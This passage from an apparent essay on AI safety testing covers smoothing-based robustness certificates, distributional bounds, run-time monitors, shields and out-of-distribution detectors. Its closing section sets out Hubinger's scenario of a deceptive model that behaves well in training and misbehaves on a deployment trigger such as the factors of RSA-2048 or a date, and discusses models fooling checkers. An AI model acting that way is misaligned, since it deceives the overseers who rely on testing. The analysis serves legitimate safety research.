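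The proof compares two overlapping clouds of noisy images, one around *x* and one around a changed image *x* + *δ*. Because the clouds overlap, *f* can't usually answer "lorry" in the first and rarely do so in the second if *δ* is small. The worst possible *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. Even then, the probability of "lorry" in the second cloud is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

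This stays above one half as long as *δ* is shorter than *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*), so *g* still answers "lorry".

Sampling yields a certificate here because the researchers smoothed the classifier. The finite-test argument relied on a second model that differs from the first at a single untested input. Random noise has zero probability of landing on that input, so both models have the same smoothed classifier. This means a smoothed classifier can't have an isolated failure, although the original still can. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to show that noisy images lie close to an error of the *original* classifier. Here it gives a minimum distance from *x* to any change in the *smoothed* classifier's answer.

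An operator who certifies *g* but deploys *f* has no guarantee. Each prediction from *g* requires many runs of *f*, though fewer than certification does. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the program returned no answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it returned no answer 1% of the time. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

Certification also trades off against accuracy, because more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The certified column gives the share of ImageNet pictures that *g* labelled correctly with at least the stated radius.

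| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 steps, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in about 1,000 pixels. Fog changes nearly every pixel. If it brightened all 150,528 colour values of an image by a tenth of the scale, the distance would be about 39, far larger than any radius in the table. These certificates therefore cover small attacks on an image but not most natural shifts.

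### Certificates over a family of distributions

Testers can also seek a guarantee for a whole family of distributions. In distributionally robust optimization, developers train a model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in a stated family:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\,:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here *ℓ* measures the size of the model's error, *d* measures how far a distribution *Q* is from the training distribution *P*, and *ρ* is the largest distance allowed. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this method among the main ways to train for robustness. Training this way doesn't by itself provide a certificate, which requires a proven upper limit on the worst average error across the allowed distributions.

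The simplest family of distributions consists of all mixtures of known groups. If a model is right on at least 85% of each group, it is right on at least 85% of any mixture of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy when the proportions change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same and no new group appears.

Another family allows the inputs themselves to change. Suppose a shift moves images by an average distance of at most *ρ* and leaves the right answers unchanged. Let *A<sub>r</sub>* be the share of the original images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. Then

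$$\text{failure rate after the shift}\;\le\;(1-A_r)+\frac{\rho}{r}$$

The first term counts every image without a large enough certificate as a failure. The second limits how many images can move by *r* or more. If *A<sub>r</sub>* is 90% at a radius of 1 and the average movement is 0.05, at most 5% of images can move that far, so the failure rate is at most 15%. The bound holds for every such shift, including ones designed to cause as many failures as possible.

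It is hard to know whether deployment stays within *ρ*. If 1,000 photographs from deployment contain no snow, snow could still make up 0.3% of all deployment photographs. If snow moves an image by 39, as in the fog calculation, that 0.3% alone adds about 0.12 to the average distance, more than twice the limit of 0.05. The operator also has no photographs from next winter. A larger *ρ* makes the assumption safer but weakens the bound, and once *ρ* reaches *r*, the formula gives no useful bound. The bounded-ratio rule for carrying test results over to deployment has the same problem.

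### Proving part and sampling the rest

If a solver can prove that most inputs are safe, the tester only needs to sample the rest. Ray and Thakkar developed this approach for ordinary computer programs. Their example is a simplified safety monitor whose input *x* is a whole number, with small numbers much more common than large ones. The program always returns "safe" when *x* is below 50. For larger values, it can fail under a complicated condition that the solver may be unable to analyse.

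One call to the solver proves that every input below 50 is safe. Under the known distribution, these inputs have a total probability of 99.43%, so the failure rate is at most 0.57% even with no further testing. The tester then samples only from inputs of 50 and above, where each draw is about 176 times as informative as an ordinary one. For example, 300 clean draws bound the failure rate there at 1%, and 1% of 0.57% is 0.0057% of all inputs. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 clean draws for the same bound.

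The final uncertainty comes from sampling error where the tester has drawn inputs, and from any regions that nobody has either proved safe or sampled. Ray and Thakkar's program, DiSE, tracks both and works on whichever is likely to shrink more for the same amount of computation. If the solver fails everywhere, the result is still valid but no better than sampling alone would give.

The proof requires an exact description of how often each input occurs. DiSE also assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input, that the input numbers vary independently, and that the solver can express the relevant conditions in simple integer arithmetic. An image classifier doesn't fit these assumptions, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph don't vary independently.

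Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply a similar approach to neural networks. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each, and weight the cells by how often inputs from them should occur in use. This gives an estimated probability of error per input, with a confidence level. However, both the robustness and the weights are estimates, and the researchers demonstrated the method only on simplified cases.

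### Restricting use and checking inputs

An operator can also make deployment more like the test. If the vehicle classifier was not trained or tested on photographs of snow, the operator can switch it off when it snows. The missing photographs then don't matter, provided the rule works. Engineers call the permitted conditions an operational design domain. Where possible, something other than the classifier, such as a visibility sensor or a map, should enforce the limits, because whatever makes the classifier wrong about vehicles may also make it wrong about the weather.

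Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a learned controller with a run-time monitor and a simpler controller that engineers have verified. When the monitor detects a problem, the simpler controller takes over. A related device, a shield, checks each action the model outputs and blocks any that would break a rule. If the rule is "never exceed 30 kilometres an hour", a working shield can enforce it for every possible image, even if nobody has verified the network. This is a worst-case guarantee for that rule only. It fails if the speedometer is wrong, and the car could still hit someone at 20 kilometres an hour.

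Some conditions are too complicated for a simple sensor to recognize, so the system needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. It misses 50 unfamiliar inputs and raises 5,900 alarms, 84% of them false. If each alarm stops a train, operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off. The 95% rate was also measured only on the unfamiliar inputs that the developers tried, and the detector may do worse on others.

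Many detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, which can be very high on inputs unlike the training data. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) give the example of a chimpanzee picture shown to classifiers with ten categories, none of which is chimpanzee. An ordinary classifier labelled it a dog with 100% confidence. Another, trained to give low confidence on unrelated pictures, gave "dog" only 15%. But after a search changed each colour value in the picture by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second classifier's confidence also reached 100%.

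The researchers then used interval bounds to train a classifier with provably low confidence around unfamiliar pictures. For the chimpanzee picture, its confidence in any category stays below 22.7% under any change of that size. With ten categories, the highest confidence can't be lower than 10%. This training barely reduced accuracy on familiar pictures. However, the guarantee must be calculated separately for each picture, so it doesn't establish that the classifier will be unsure about every unfamiliar picture.

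A monitor also can't check most answers directly because, as *Science of Safe AI* notes, the right answer usually isn't available while a system is running. The monitor has to rely on signs such as low confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong on an input that looks familiar.

### Failure rates or worst cases

These methods support different claims, and researchers disagree about which claims a safety test should support. Some want to know how often a model will fail on realistic inputs, while others want evidence that it will never do certain things.

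Reliability engineers generally favour failure rates. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that searches for adversarial examples can waste a testing budget on inputs that are unrealistic or that the system will rarely meet. They propose searching for failures that are reasonably likely in use, because fixing those improves reliability most. Some machine-learning researchers have similarly questioned the practical value of robustness to small, bounded changes. Uesato and colleagues cite several such papers, including one from 2018 by Justin Gilmer and others. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts such changes with those that cameras actually face, such as rain and fog.

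A failure rate also helps with decisions that a single failure can't settle. Ray and Thakkar imagine a warning system that alerts pilots too late at certain combinations of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground. To judge how serious this is, the aviation authority needs to know how often those combinations occur across the fleet. Replacing the component may require recertifying the aircraft, so it matters whether the current failure rate already meets the requirement.

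Evan Hubinger argues for a worst-case standard in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on Paul Christiano's ideas. Under this standard, a model must behave "acceptably" on every input. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable, but behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge should not. Under a good definition of "acceptable", Christiano says, people can be happy with a model that is always acceptable and does well on average, and requiring acceptability doesn't make training much harder.

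One of Hubinger's reasons is that an average guarantee lapses when the distribution changes. Another is that small risks add up over many uses, even without a shift. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in *m* independent tests and people then use it *n* times under the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in use is

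$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, a million uses carry a 50% risk of at least one such act. To reduce the risk to 1%, the tester would need about 99 million clean tests.

Hubinger's most worrying case is a model that behaves well until it has evidence that it is no longer in training. It might start misbehaving when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had publicly factored when Hubinger wrote. No tester could produce that input, but the model might receive it in deployment once somebody published the factors. A simpler trigger is the date, which could make many copies of the model misbehave on the same day. A low average failure rate over the preceding years would not protect against this.

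Christiano proposes dealing with triggers that testers can't produce by requiring an adversary only to *describe* a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". A checker, perhaps with tools for examining the model's internals, would then judge whether the model would behave unacceptably there. The checker would need to be well calibrated about situations that nobody can create, and the model must not be able to fool it. Hubinger presents this as a research agenda and doesn't report trying it on a model.

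A failure rate can be a suitable standard even when failures cause severe harm. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million safe miles. The company can still set its standard as a rate, with a limit of one crash in 100 million miles. A rate is a poor standard if no amount of benefit could make up for one failure, or if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Neither is likely for the vehicle classifier, so a failure rate in real fog is the more useful result. For an AI agent that could do irreversible harm, I would give the worst-case argument more weight.

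But a worst-case standard is only as good as its definition of "unacceptable", which nobody can fully specify. Kohli and colleagues point out that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. The same act can also be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Even Ziegler and colleagues' narrow rule against injuring story characters was hard to apply. Contractors sometimes disagreed about whether a passage described an injury, so a third person had to decide. In one passage that the first classifier missed, a character insisted that they were fine, and another replied that the hand they were looking at was "your only one", which implied an injury without mentioning a wound.

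Supporters of a worst-case standard can reply that they need only a rule that excludes the worst acts, not a complete definition of good behaviour. They can draw the rule cautiously, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they treated uncertain passages as injurious in training. Hubinger assumes that the rule is clear enough for a model to learn. That is plausible for "never send money without approval", which a program can check, but much less so for "never deceive anyone".

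The same objection applies to failure rates, because a tester can't count failures without deciding what a failure is. But a few mistakes in that decision change the measured rate only slightly. If the judges are wrong about one case in 1,000, the rate is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. A claim that a model *never* behaves unacceptably, however, could be false because of a single act that the definition left out.
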